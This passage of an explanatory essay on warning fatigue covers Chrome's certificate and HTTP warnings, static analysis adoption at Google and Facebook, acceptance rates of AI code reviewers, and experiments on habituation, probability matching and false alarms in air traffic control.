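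The browsers' warnings also looked different. Firefox's had a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in its title. In a later field experiment, Felt and colleagues found that design accounted for between a third and a half of the difference in how often users of the two browsers heeded warnings. When they briefly showed a version of the Firefox warning in Chrome, the share of warnings that users heeded rose from about 30 to 44 percent.

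### The Chrome redesign

Google then designed a new certificate warning. The old one was titled "The site's security certificate is not trusted!" and had a paragraph about certificates and operating systems that required an eleventh-grade reading level. Its two buttons, one for leaving and one for continuing, were equally prominent. The new warning was titled "Your connection is not private" and had one sentence explaining that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords or credit card numbers. The new text required a reading level between sixth and seventh grade.

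The designers also made the safe choice much easier to see by putting it on a bright blue button and moving the link for continuing behind a grey one labelled "Advanced". Felt and colleagues call this opinionated design, meaning that designers use the layout to recommend an action, even to people who don't read the words. The designers gave the page a grey background and kept red backgrounds for malware and phishing, partly so that false certificate alarms would not discredit the more accurate warnings. Google has since divided its site warnings further. According to UA.News' *Google launches suspicious site warnings in Chrome*, which relays a report in The Verge, a site that resembles known scams gets a pop-up over a dimmed page, while one that Chrome identifies as dangerous still gets the full red screen.

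To separate the effects of wording and layout, the team ran a month-long experiment in mid-2014 on people using early versions of Chrome. It assigned users pseudorandomly to one of four warnings and measured adherence, the share of warnings after which the user did not continue. Each warning appeared about 4,000 to 4,600 times.

| Version of the warning | Adherence |
|---|---|
| Old text, old layout | 30.9% |
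| New text, old layout | 32.1% |
| New text, new layout, grey | 58.3% |
| New text, new layout, yellow | 53.3% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the layout. The new text added only 1.2 points, although that version also had a slightly larger button for continuing, which could have hidden a small benefit of the text.

Google released the grey version to all Chrome users in August 2014. Among those who shared their data, adherence rose from 37 percent in the last month of the old warning to 62 percent just after the release. A new warning can attract attention because it is new, but adherence was still 61 percent in December and early January. However, most users saw no more than one certificate warning a month, so they had little chance to get used to the new design. The result is therefore good evidence that layout can change behaviour when warnings are rare, but weaker evidence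 about a doctor who sees dozens of alerts in a shift.

### Did people understand the new warning?

Felt and colleagues wanted people to understand the danger and considered adherence without understanding second best. They tested understanding with one-question online surveys, which drew 7,537 responses and compared the new text with the old Chrome text and the text of three other browsers. One question asked whether ignoring the warning while checking email might let a hacker read the email (the correct answer) or give the computer malware. With the new text, 49.2 percent chose correctly, compared with 37.7 percent for the old Chrome text, but random guessing would produce about the same result as the new text.

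People also overestimated how much was at risk. When asked what a hacker could see if they ignored the warning on Bank of America's site, 18 percent of those who saw the new text correctly chose only bank statements, while 65 percent chose an answer that also included their friends' photos and the documents on their computer. Respondents did better at judging false alarms. They correctly rated an attack as more likely on a banking site than on a film site, since banks seldom misconfigure their certificates. They did so whichever text they saw, so the new wording does not explain this result.

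Egelman and colleagues had also found that people could behave safely without understanding the threat. Nearly a third of the participants who heeded the phishing warnings thought that doing so would cancel their orders, because they still believed the emails were real. Closing the warning was the safe choice, so two others were protected even though they did not read it. They closed it and clicked the link again four or five times before concluding that the site was broken.

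The design that protects people when a warning is correct also keeps them away from sites they had good reason to visit when it is false. Chrome recorded about 20 million certificate warnings in the first weeks after the release, so a 25-point rise means people heeded about 5 million more of them. If, for illustration, 1 percent were real attacks and people responded to real and false warnings alike, the new design would have stopped 50,000 visits during attacks and almost 5 million harmless ones. Felt and colleagues didn't know the true proportion, or whether people were more careful during real attacks. Their data show that more people obeyed the warning, but not that they became better at judging when to obey it.

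Akhawe and Felt describe a view among some security specialists that warnings should discourage people from visiting even harmless sites with faulty certificates, because losing visitors puts pressure on the sites' owners, who never see the warning, to fix the certificates.

### Removing the causes of false warnings

Akhawe and Felt wanted users to heed every certificate warning, but they thought browsers should first make false warnings as rare as possible, which a better layout does not do. They found that untrusted issuers caused 56 percent of Chrome's certificate warnings, mismatched names 25 percent and expired certificates 17.6 percent. The untrusted issuer is typically a site owner who has signed their own certificate. They noted that some experimental systems could do without a trusted authority by checking whether observers elsewhere on the network saw the same certificate. Those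 systems would eliminate the untrusted-issuer warnings but not the ones about mismatched names.

Much of the remaining work falls to site owners, and it has become easier. *Adapting your website for Chrome’s “Ask-before-HTTP” warning*, a guide from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, notes that many authorities now issue free certificates and that common server software can obtain them automatically. Owners who use these services have little reason to sign their own certificates and are less likely to forget a renewal.

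### Warning before sites without encryption

Some websites have no certificate because they still use HTTP, the older, unencrypted version of HTTPS. Someone on the same network can read or alter the data sent between an HTTP site and its visitors. For years Chrome marked HTTP pages only with a passive "Not Secure" label in the address bar. People often overlooked the label, and it appeared after the connection had exposed their data.

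Google instead wanted Chrome to ask users for permission before connecting to an HTTP site, but there were too many such sites. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS accounted for 30 to 45 percent of page loads in Chrome in 2015 and 95 to 99 percent around 2020. In 2023, 5 to 10 percent of traffic was still unencrypted, and Google said the web wasn't quite ready for such a warning by default, according to 9to5Google's *Google says 5-10% of web traffic still HTTP as Chrome gets more* (2023).

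In October 2025 Thompson and colleagues announced that, from October 2026, Chrome would by default ask users for permission before opening HTTP sites. They expected that warning about every HTTP page would be very disruptive, so they reduced the number of warnings. Chrome first tries to connect over HTTPS and warns only if that fails. It remembers permission for 15 days and renews it at each visit, so a regular visitor to an HTTP site may see the warning only once. It also doesn't warn about private addresses, such as a home router's settings page. Owners can't easily get certificates for these addresses, and only someone on the local network could attack them. On Linux computers, excluding private sites raises the HTTPS share from 84 to nearly 97 percent. Google also contacted the companies responsible for the most HTTP traffic. Many used HTTP only to redirect visitors instantly to an encrypted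 page and had never got round to changing it.

Thompson and colleagues first tested the setting on a small percentage of users. The median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and the user at the 95th percentile saw fewer than three. ITmedia's *Chromeで「HTTPサイトにつなぐと警告」が標準に* (2026) reports that Google turned the setting on in April 2026 for the more than one billion people who had chosen enhanced protection, and announced on 21 October that it was on for everyone. Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (2026) reports that, in early data from the rollout, nearly 95 percent of desktop users saw no HTTP warning in a given week and fewer than 1 percent saw three or more. Those are fewer warnings than the experiment had suggested, though all of these figures come from Google.

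They also measure how often people see the warning, not how they respond to it. Most people see so few warnings that overload is unlikely, but those who often read old websites will see more, many of them for pages that pose little practical danger. Scripting News (2026), a blog that has some of its own archives on HTTP, complained in December that Chrome was deceiving readers about a post from 2000. The blogger conceded that the warning was "strictly true" but objected that it didn't say the site itself was secure. His readers are much like a doctor who gets a correct interaction alert for a patient who has taken both drugs safely for years. Google would have to track the clickthrough rate among the people who see the warning most to find out whether they are learning to dismiss it.

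## Why do programmers ignore code-checking tools, and what won their attention back?

A browser can only warn about a bad certificate if the code that checks certificates works. In 2014 a mistake nicknamed "goto fail" caused a widely used encryption library to accept invalid certificates. One of Google's code-checking tools would have caught it, according to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, a 2018 article by engineers at the company. The tool reports any "if" statement that lacks curly braces, which mark the lines that depend on the condition. Without braces, only the next line depends on it, so a stray line after that runs whether or not the condition is true.

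A linter is a program that reads code and reports breaches of style rules and suspicious patterns. It is a simple kind of static analyser, which is any tool that examines code without running it. A static analyser's report can be correct but useless. For example, a programmer hunting for a bug may disable a block of code for a few minutes, and an analyser may then report that the block can never run. She disabled the block on purpose, so the message only gets in her way.

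Google's engineers list several reasons why programmers ignore code-checking tools. The findings may arrive too slowly or outside the programmer's normal work. They may be hard to understand, not make clear what to do, or describe a problem that never occurs in practice. Fixing the code may take too much work or risk breaking something else. Programmers may also distrust a tool because of its false alarms, but most of these reasons apply even when the analysis is right.

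### Google's failed attempts

Between 2006 and 2011 Google tried three times to get its engineers to use FindBugs, a free tool that checks Java code for patterns that often cause bugs. At first FindBugs ran every night over the company's entire codebase and listed its findings on a dashboard. It found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers visited the dashboard because it was outside their usual work and they had trouble telling new problems from old ones.

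A small team then sorted the new findings by hand and filed bug reports for the most important. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week reviewing FindBugs warnings. They reviewed 3,954 of the 9,473 warnings and filed bug reports for 1,746, but fixed only 640, or 16 percent of those reviewed. Many warnings were about real bugs that the engineers did not think were worth fixing.

For the third attempt, the team moved the findings into code review, where another Google engineer has to read and approve each change before it joins the shared code. FindBugs checked the change too, and its findings appeared as comments beside the reviewer's. Google dropped this system in 2011, when it replaced its review software. Developers had lost confidence in it because so many findings seemed pointless. They could also hide findings they disliked, so colleagues working on the same code saw different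 lists. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) adds that results were often late or out of date. By 2014 only 35 developers at Google still used the command-line version of FindBugs, and 20 of them used it just once that year.

Engineers at Google and elsewhere now recommend showing findings during code review, but Google's third attempt did that and failed. Showing findings at the right moment does not help much if programmers have learned to expect bad ones.

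### The effective false positive

Google's next system, Tricorder, also shows findings as comments during code review. By default, it shows most of them only on lines the programmer has just changed. Google also began to judge its analysers by their "effective false positives", which are findings that programmers see but take no positive action on. These include correct findings that programmers ignore, but not mistaken ones that lead them to make the code clearer.

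The standard makes the tool's developers responsible for misunderstandings. One Google check warned programmers who gave a text-formatting function too many values. The function accepted only %s as a placeholder. About once a week, someone who had used other placeholders complained that the check was wrong because the number of placeholders matched the number of values. The check was right every time, and the complaints stopped after the team added to the message that only %s was accepted. New wording had done little for Chrome's certificate warning, but these programmers had read the message closely enough to dispute it. For another analyser, Sadowski and colleagues traced 75 percent of the complaints to confusing wording.

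An effective false positive rate is essentially an override rate, so, as with Hospitals A and B, it can't show whether people were right to ignore a finding. Google uses the rate to decide which checks need work. This is reasonable if a missed bug does little harm, and Google can correct most of its online services quickly. Its engineers acknowledge that people who write software for aircraft or medical devices may need other tools. A hospital that switched off every alert its doctors ignored would lose many of its kidney alerts, and Nanji's outpatient reviewers found that doctors were usually wrong to override those.

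Google set the limit for findings in code review at 10 percent effective false positives. One of the engineers chose this number "somewhat arbitrarily", according to a footnote in the 2018 article, but the article reports that it seems to suit developers and matches the cutoff at other companies. A new check must also be easy to understand, suggest a clear fix and concern something that matters. Sadowski and colleagues add that a check shouldn't fire too often, because a pattern that appears everywhere is probably not causing real trouble.

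Google is stricter about the compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run. Compilers can print warnings and carry on, but developers at Google ignored these warnings, so the company stopped showing them for its main languages. A check there now either stops the build, like a hard stop in a hospital, or is left out of the compiler. A compiler check must produce no effective false positives, and before enabling it, engineers must fix every existing instance of the problem so that the check does not block other people's work. While preparing one such check, they found and fixed 31 instances of a bug that made a program silently ignore part of its data.

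### The "Not useful" button

Each Tricorder finding has a "Not useful" button, which also lets the programmer file a complaint with the team that owns the check. The human reviewer can click "Please fix" to ask the author of the change to deal with the finding. If the tool offers a correction, the author can click "Apply fix". Google calculates a score for each analyser from these clicks:

not-useful rate = "Not useful" ÷ ("Not useful" + "Please fix" + "Apply fix")

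In 2015, an analyser whose rate reached 10 percent went on probation, and its author had to show progress. Above 25 percent, Google could switch it off immediately, though it usually worked with the author instead. By 2018, the team was disabling any analyser above 10 percent until the author improved it, and it rarely had to disable one permanently. Developers could also use the clicks to find new faults. In 2014, the rate for a check on code documentation jumped after someone introduced a bug into it, and its developer used the complaints to find the cause.

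Early in Tricorder's history, developers could hide the results of particular linters. In a book chapter on static analysis, Google says that annoyed users complained as soon as it removed this option. The team asked what was wrong and found that the C++ linter was also checking files in another language, Objective-C, where its findings were useless. The team fixed this, and switched off the HTML linter after finding that it was hardly ever right. Developers had been hiding these results instead of reporting them, so the people who could repair the linters hadn't heard about the problems.

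Sadowski and colleagues report that on an average day Tricorder produced 93,000 findings, and that reviewers clicked "Please fix" on 716 and "Not useful" on 48. By January 2018 it was checking about 50,000 changes a day. Each day, reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times, authors applied about 3,000 automatic fixes, and "Not useful" was clicked 250 times, or about 3 percent of these 2018 responses.

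That rate leaves out findings that programmers silently ignore, which Google counts as effective false positives. Suppose an analyser shows 100 findings, and programmers click to fix ten, mark one as not useful and ignore the other 89. The not-useful rate is 9 percent, just inside the limit, but the effective false positive rate is 90 percent.

Sadowski and colleagues acknowledge that people may ignore a finding without clicking. They add that many programmers fix a problem in their own editor before the reviewer sees it, and these uncounted fixes create an error in the other direction. Google could not measure how many findings developers actually viewed, and most of the 93,000 were hidden by default because they concerned unchanged lines. The chapter gives an overall effective false positive rate of just below 5 percent, but this probably comes from the same clicks, and the share of findings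 that developers acted on remains unknown.

Other evidence suggests that Google's programmers started to pay attention. After Tricorder began flagging one kind of redundant code, the number of instances across the codebase fell, as programmers fixed old ones and stopped writing new ones. Many developers had worried that a check suggesting more readable Java would be too noisy, but they eventually wanted more of its results. By January 2018, 2,500 projects had turned on at least one of about 70 optional analyses, which suggests that their programmers were not tired of the tool.

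All of this comes from the people who built Tricorder. They also changed the accuracy and timing of the findings, the suggested fixes and the handling of complaints more or less together, so it is hard to say how much each change helped.

### Facebook's test of timing

Facebook's engineers came closer to isolating the effect of timing. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes the introduction of Infer, an analyser that follows a program's behaviour across many files. At first, Infer ran nightly on all the code for Facebook's Android app. The team reviewed the results and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. The team believed fewer than 20 percent of Infer's reports were false, but the developers fixed almost none of the issues they were assigned.

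The team then had Infer comment during code review, and developers fixed more than 70 percent of the issues it reported. Distefano and colleagues stress that the analysis and its false alarm rate had not changed. Facebook's developers gave two reasons. To deal with an issue from the nightly list, they had to drop their current task and recall how other code worked, but during code review they already had the relevant code in mind. Comments on a new change also almost always reach the right person, while an issue from the list might have nothing to do with the person who received it, and whoever caused it might have left the company.

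The code being checked changed along with the timing. The nightly run covered code already in use, while the comments covered problems a programmer had just introduced. Problems in old code are probably less important on average, because testing, code review and user complaints have already exposed many of the serious ones. A survey at Google supports this explanation. Developers who saw an error while compiling considered 74 percent of the issues real problems, compared with 21 percent for developers who received corrections for the same kinds of error in existing code. Google's engineers attribute this to the earlier removal of the serious bugs. Repairing old code also risks breaking something that works. Facebook's result is therefore good evidence for checking new code as people write it, but the jump from almost nothing to 70 percent overstates the effect of timing alone.

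A separate list can still work if going through it is someone's job. Facebook built another analyser, Zoncolan, to find security and privacy flaws in the code behind its website. Security engineers receive all its alarms on a dashboard, where they can sort them and pass real flaws to the product teams. During code review, an alarm usually goes first to the security engineer on duty. Zoncolan comments directly on a programmer's change only for the types of flaw it identifies most reliably. In one six-month period, the dashboard led to fixes for 122 severe flaws, and the checks during review prevented another 211. Specialists therefore reject most of the false alarms, and ordinary programmers seldom see them.

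### How many false alarms will programmers tolerate?

Facebook's 70 percent fix rate is a stricter measure than Google's score, because it counts every ignored issue against the tool. If developers leave 30 percent unfixed, up to 30 percent are effective false positives, which is three times Google's limit. The fix rate was only about 50 percent for Infer's warnings about data races (errors in which two parts of a program use the same memory at the same time). Developers told the team they valued these warnings anyway, because such errors are very hard to track down by other means. Distefano and colleagues also tolerate more false alarms for flaws that could expose private data than for matters of style.

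When more than about 30 percent of the reports from Coverity's commercial code analyser were false, customers started to ignore the tool, and real bugs got lost among the false ones. Customers also became quicker to dismiss complicated reports as false without working through them, even when the reports were correct, and each of these dismissals lowered their opinion of the tool further. The company aimed to keep false reports below 20 percent for its established checks, and it abandoned some analyses because customers could not understand the results. The first few reports mattered more than later ones, and a customer might dismiss the whole product if the first three or so were wrong.

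These percentages measure different things. Coverity's figure refers to reports that were wrong, while Google's limit covers correct reports that developers didn't care about. All three accounts come from companies describing their own tools, and none randomly assigned programmers to different false alarm rates to see when they gave up, though Coverity's figure does draw on experience with many customers. It also seems reasonable that people will tolerate more false alarms when a correct report saves them days of work, as Facebook's developers did with data races.

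### AI code reviewers

A linter applies fixed rules, so its owner can find the rule that annoys people and switch it off. An AI code reviewer is a language model that can comment on anything in a proposed change. It can find mistakes that nobody thought to write a rule for, but it can also produce a plausible objection to almost any code.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenAI decided to let its reviewer miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because people will bypass a noisy reviewer. Under the paper's rule, the reviewer should comment only if the expected benefit of a correct finding is greater than the effort of checking it plus the expected harm from a false alarm. Even a correct comment may fail this test, such as one pointing out a typo in a note in someone's personal research notebook.

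An AI reviewer with better information can raise fewer false alarms without missing more real problems. Given only the changed lines, GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the rest of the code and the ability to run it, the model caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. OpenAI then trained a version specifically for code review, which improved the results further.

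Authors changed their code after 52.7 percent of the reviewer's comments. The share was 53 percent for code written by people and 46 percent for code generated entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. More than 80 percent of reactions to the comments were positive, though that figure excludes people who did not react.

Other AI reviewers appear to have done much worse. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis in which developers addressed 60 percent of comments from human reviewers but 0.9 to 19.2 percent of those from AI reviewers. Even colleagues' comments would fail Google's 10 percent limit if every ignored comment counted against it. OpenAI's reviewer comes close to the human figure, but on different projects and by the company's own count.

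*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 22,000 comments by 16 AI review tools on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and review proposed changes. Developers were more likely to change the code if a comment was short, contained a code snippet and came from a tool that attaches comments to specific lines. They were also more likely to do so if they had asked for the review, perhaps because they were readier to use it.

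One tool produced 19,549 of the comments, nearly nine for every pull request it reviewed. It puts its comments at the end of all the changes to a file, so the developer has to work out which lines each one refers to. Some of the trouble may therefore come from how the tool presents its comments and not from the language model. Sun and colleagues also chose their tools in January 2025, and many of them used models that are now well out of date.

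Chowdhury and colleagues examined whether poor comments cause people to abandon pull requests, using a collection of pull requests written by AI agents. Developers merged 45 percent of the 281 that only automated reviewers had commented on, compared with 68 percent of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. Developers closed 98 of the 281 without merging them. The researchers searched the comments on those 98 for keywords that suggest a serious problem, such as a crash or a security hole. On 59 of the 98 pull requests, no more than 30 percent of the comments contained such keywords.

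The researchers conclude that noise contributes substantially to abandonment, but the study can't establish that. They did not do the same count for pull requests that developers merged, which might have had just as many trivial comments. People may also leave a pull request to the bots because nobody wants it, in which case it would probably fail whatever the bots wrote. The researchers also acknowledge that a keyword search will miss useful comments that use other words.

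The main acceptance figures count different things:

| Source and tool | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Sadowski and colleagues, Google's Tricorder | about 5% | "Not useful" clicks, as a share of three kinds of click |
| Distefano and colleagues, Facebook's Infer | over 70% | Issues raised in code review that developers fixed |
| Trębacz and colleagues, OpenAI's reviewer | 52.7% | Comments followed by a code change |
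| Chowdhury and colleagues, citing earlier research on AI reviewers | 0.9–19.2% | Comments that developers addressed |

The last three rows are roughly comparable, but Google's is not. Even among those three, a code change does not prove that the comment was right. Developers often used Codex to respond to comments from OpenAI's reviewer. If an agent can make the change in a minute, a developer may accept a doubtful suggestion because that is easier than thinking about it. The same convenience may help to explain Bloomberg's high figure. Its B-Assist tool suggests ready-made corrections to engineers who know the code and are already working on the change. They accepted 74.56 percent, according to *An Empirical Study of Java Code Improvements* (2025). For the same study, researchers sent 57 corrections of their own to software projects, whose maintainers had accepted 12 (21 percent) by the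 time of writing, with others still waiting for review.

A review bot's score can also depend on how the company counts pull requests where the bot makes no suggestions. *The Verification Stack* (2026), by the coding-agent developer OpenHands, defines precision as the share of its review bot's suggestions that developers incorporate, but gives a pull request a perfect score if the bot makes no suggestions. Suppose a bot comments on 40 of 100 pull requests, and developers adopt half of its suggestions on each. Counting only those 40 gives a precision of 50 percent. If the company averages over all 100, the 60 without suggestions raise it to 80 percent. This rule rewards a bot for leaving good code alone, which makes some sense, but it also rewards the bot for overlooking a bug. OpenHands separately measures the share of adopted suggestions that came from the bot, but that figure also leaves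 out bugs that neither the bot nor a person noticed.

Missed bugs are much harder to count than unwanted comments, because programmers can't give feedback on a warning that never appeared. Facebook uses security reviews and reports from outsiders to look for flaws that Zoncolan should have caught, and had found about 11 when Distefano and colleagues wrote. OpenAI tests its reviewer on bugs that people have already identified, which leaves out those that nobody has found. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may treat a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe. If the reviewer leaves out doubtful findings, a review without comments may mean either that the code is sound or that the reviewer left out a possible bug.

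## Why do people stop responding to repeated warnings?

Google's programmers could say why they ignored a finding, but people often don't notice their attention fading. Interviews and surveys therefore don't distinguish well between habituation, learned distrust and overload. An experiment can separate them if it repeats a warning without making it less accurate, makes an alarm less accurate without changing how it looks, or gives people more alerts at once without changing their accuracy or appearance. Several studies come close to doing this, though none does it perfectly.

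### Habituation

Psychologists usually explain habituation as an automatic comparison. When someone first sees a warning, their brain forms a model of it. If the next thing they see matches the model, the brain responds less strongly, and if it differs, the response recovers.

People's response to a repeated warning starts to decline almost at once. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) found that activity in the brain's visual-processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and fell further with later exposures. The study measured this activity using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow.

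That finding doesn't show whether people recover after a break. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, scanned the brains of 15 people once a day for five days while tracking their eye movements. Each day they saw 40 computer warnings four times each, mixed in with ordinary screenshots, and rated how serious each warning was. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the other half were "polymorphic", meaning their appearance changed each time. They might have an added symbol or a red background, or they might jiggle or zoom as they appeared.

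People's eyes stopped at an average of 9.1 points on each image on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Activity in the brain's visual areas also fell with repetition. The researchers showed 20 new screenshots every day as a baseline, which let them distinguish habituation from the tiredness of lying in a scanner.

Attention recovered only partly overnight. According to the team's model, people made about 0.76 fewer eye fixations on a warning's fourth showing of the day than on its first. By the first showing of the next day, they had regained 0.37, roughly half. The brain scans also showed overnight recovery, though it was no longer significant on the last day. Someone who loses more attention each day than they regain each night will gradually pay less attention to warnings.

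Changing a warning's appearance slowed this decline but didn't stop it. Within a day, fixations fell by about 0.31 with each repeat of a fixed warning and about 0.20 with each repeat of a changing one. The advantage was smaller over the whole week, when attention to the changing warnings fell about a fifth more slowly. The changing warnings also showed no advantage overnight, although the researchers had predicted one.

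Eye movements are only indirect evidence about behaviour. A person may only glance at a familiar warning and still obey it, because they already know what it means. The participants also viewed 260 images a day, far more than anyone would see in ordinary work, and nothing depended on their answers.

### The three-week field test

Vance and his colleagues therefore tested whether people's decisions change too. They built an app store and asked students to install and rank three apps from it on their own Android phones every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, a screen listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them through the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data, and required them to pass a quiz on these permissions before starting.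 They also told the students, falsely, that the store was unconnected with the study and that its apps might be dangerous.

The study included the 102 of 134 students who took part long enough. They saw an average of 4.74 permission screens a day, and about 37 percent of the screens listed one of the forbidden permissions. The screen always looked the same for 55 students and changed among 16 designs for the other 47. Both groups began by rejecting 87 percent of the risky apps. After three weeks, the rate had fallen to 55 percent with the fixed screen and 76 percent with the changing one.

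The students still remembered the rules and cared about them. In a survey at the end, they rated their concern about the risky permissions at 6 out of 7 on average, compared with 2 for the harmless ones. The fixed screen also interrupted them only five times a day, and many hospital doctors see far more alerts than that. It seems people can become a third less cautious in three weeks without changing their minds about the danger.

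Vance and colleagues acknowledge that students may also have learned that the warnings were empty, because nothing bad happened when they installed a risky app. This would be the cry-wolf effect. But installing a risky app was equally harmless in both groups, so the effect can't explain why they ended 21 points apart. The changing design must have caused that gap, most likely by holding attention. Distrust could still explain some or all of the 11 points that the changing group lost. So could boredom, or impatience to finish, because a student who rejected an app had to look for another one.

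Like many hospital alerts, the permission screen kept the same frame while the information inside it varied, so a student who recognised the frame and skipped the text would miss the one line that mattered. In a 2013 experiment that Vance and colleagues describe, Bravo-Lillo and others showed people the same dialog box repeatedly in quick succession and then changed its text. Only 14 percent noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the box more often cut the share who noticed to about a third.

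If habituation is the problem, a designer can vary the warning's appearance or show it less often. Breaks also seemed to help in the field test, where the odds that a student would reject a risky app were about 2.2 times as high after a break of a day or more, though this estimate is imprecise. Even small changes to a warning may help. Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón found in 2007 that people ignored a warning less often in risky situations when its buttons changed places at random, presumably because they could no longer click out of habit.

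But changing a warning's design doesn't make false alarms any more worth reading. The study also lasted only three weeks, and the students were still becoming less careful when it ended. Nobody knows whether 16 versions would hold their attention for a year.

### Can people habituate to a warning they have never seen?

Phones and computers show many messages that have nothing to do with danger. Vance and colleagues cite an analysis of 40,191 Android users who received nearly 26 notifications a day on average. If habituation depends on a match between what people see and what they remember, dismissing these messages could teach people to dismiss a security warning that looks like them. Egelman's participants mistook Internet Explorer's phishing warning for the familiar certificate warning, which suggests this may happen, but his study wasn't designed to test it.

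*The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment on 600 people recruited online. The participants believed they were looking at random websites, and had ten seconds to decide whether each picture of Batman was a photograph or a drawing. After each picture, a small box showed their score, and they had to click "continue" to dismiss it. Once, a security message appeared instead of the score. Half of the participants saw it after their first picture, before any score boxes, and half saw it after their fifteenth, when they had already dismissed 14.

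The score box imitated the one Firefox shows when a website asks for the user's location. The security messages resembled the score box to different degrees, from a realistic location request to a plain window for saving a program. The percentages below were calculated from the odds the researchers report.

| Security message, most similar to the score box first | Accepted with no score boxes before it | Accepted after 14 score boxes |
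|---|---|---|
| Website wants your location | 25% | 46% |
| Website wants to install a browser extension | 25% | 39% |
| Save a program file | 3% | 3% |
| Open a spreadsheet containing macros (small programs) | 13% | 8% |

People who had dismissed 14 harmless boxes were much more likely to accept the location request, although they had never seen it during the task. The result for the extension is weaker, because it was statistically significant only in a one-tailed test, which counts a difference in just the predicted direction, and its confidence interval includes the possibility of no effect. Acceptance did not increase for the two messages that looked least like the score box. The spreadsheet result is fairly good evidence against a large carry-over, but so few people accepted the program file that the data are compatible with anything from a large fall to a sevenfold rise in the odds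 of acceptance.

To check whether people were just getting tired, the researchers showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck in place of a security message. People reacted to the duck at about the same speed after one picture as after fifteen, so general fatigue is unlikely to explain the results. But participants may have learned where to click to get rid of the score box, as Vance and colleagues acknowledge, and that practice would help them respond to a location request with buttons in a similar place. In either case, designers should make the warning look and work differently.

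In a later paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings*, the same group (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2025) reports two field experiments and another fMRI study. They reduced the carry-over by giving warnings a different look or a different way of responding. They argue that the carry-over is unconscious and can happen even to someone who could easily tell a warning from a notification if asked. If so, training people to recognise warnings would do little good. The findings also count against the usual advice to give all of a program's messages a consistent appearance.

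### Learned distrust

To isolate distrust, an experimenter has to vary how often an alarm is true while keeping the alarm itself the same. The psychologist James Bliss and his colleagues did this in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995). Participants worked on a demanding task while alarms of differing reliability interrupted them. About 90 percent of them matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, which psychologists call probability matching. If six in ten alarms were true, they responded to roughly six in ten. The rest responded to nearly all the alarms or almost none.

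Matching shows that people learn how reliable an alarm is, but it's a poor way to use that knowledge. Suppose 75 percent of alarms are true and nothing distinguishes the true ones. Someone who responds to every alarm is right 75 percent of the time, while someone who responds to a random 75 percent of them is right only 62.5 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), because they ignore some true alarms and still answer some false ones. Only 10 percent of the bookkeeper's 80 alerts are right, so matching would lead her to check 8 of them and catch, on average, fewer than one of the 8 real mistakes.

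Ancker and colleagues suggest that probability matching may help explain how doctors respond to drug alerts. This would account for high override rates even if no one were tired or careless, and the remedy would be more accurate alerts.

An alarm can also miss a real problem, and misses affect people differently from false alarms. Researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which means relaxing when it is silent. The bookkeeper complies if she checks a payment that her assistant flags, and she relies on the assistant if she lets the other 920 payments through unchecked. One would expect false alarms to reduce her compliance and misses to reduce her reliance, so that a designer could choose which to protect.

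Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) found that compliance and reliance are not so separate. In their study, *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, 32 students steered a moving target on a screen while monitoring a system for faults with the help of an automatic alert. The alert was prone to false alarms for some students and to misses for others. Misses seemed to affect only reliance, while false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance and hurt overall performance more.

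The likely reason is that people see every false alarm but may never learn about an error the system missed. A bookkeeper who has just cleared her tenth needless alert may conclude that the assistant doesn't understand invoices and start checking the unflagged payments too, which leaves her with the interruptions on top of the original work. The experiment was small and used students with no experience of the system, so it doesn't show how large this effect would be among professionals. But it suggests that a designer who accepts more false alarms to catch more errors may lose some of the benefit, because users will also trust the absence of a warning less.

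Hospital staff who monitor patients with wearable sensors seem to have reacted in a similar way. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of nursing research, covers 48 studies that looked at alerts, and 30 of them reported mainly negative effects. Frequent false alarms led staff to ignore alerts, including some that could have indicated a patient was getting worse. In some cases staff switched the alarms off because of earlier experience with them.

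### Air traffic controllers and the cry-wolf effect

False alarms don't always make people stop responding to warnings. Air traffic control software alerts a controller when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analysed the flight paths and controllers' actions around 495 real alerts. About 45 percent of the alerts were false, with rates from 28 to 58 percent at different control centres.

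Controllers at the centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored the true ones or responded more slowly. In many cases, controllers had changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They were watching the same aircraft as the software and could judge for themselves whether an alert was right.

This is good evidence that experienced people can live with a high rate of false alarms, and it comes from real work instead of a laboratory. But the researchers compared centres that already differed instead of assigning controllers to more or less accurate software. More than half of the controllers' alerts were also true, while reviewers judged about 7 percent of the alerts in the Seoul emergency department appropriate. Controllers who expect about half of their alerts to be real have much more reason to look at them than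 doctors who expect very few to be.

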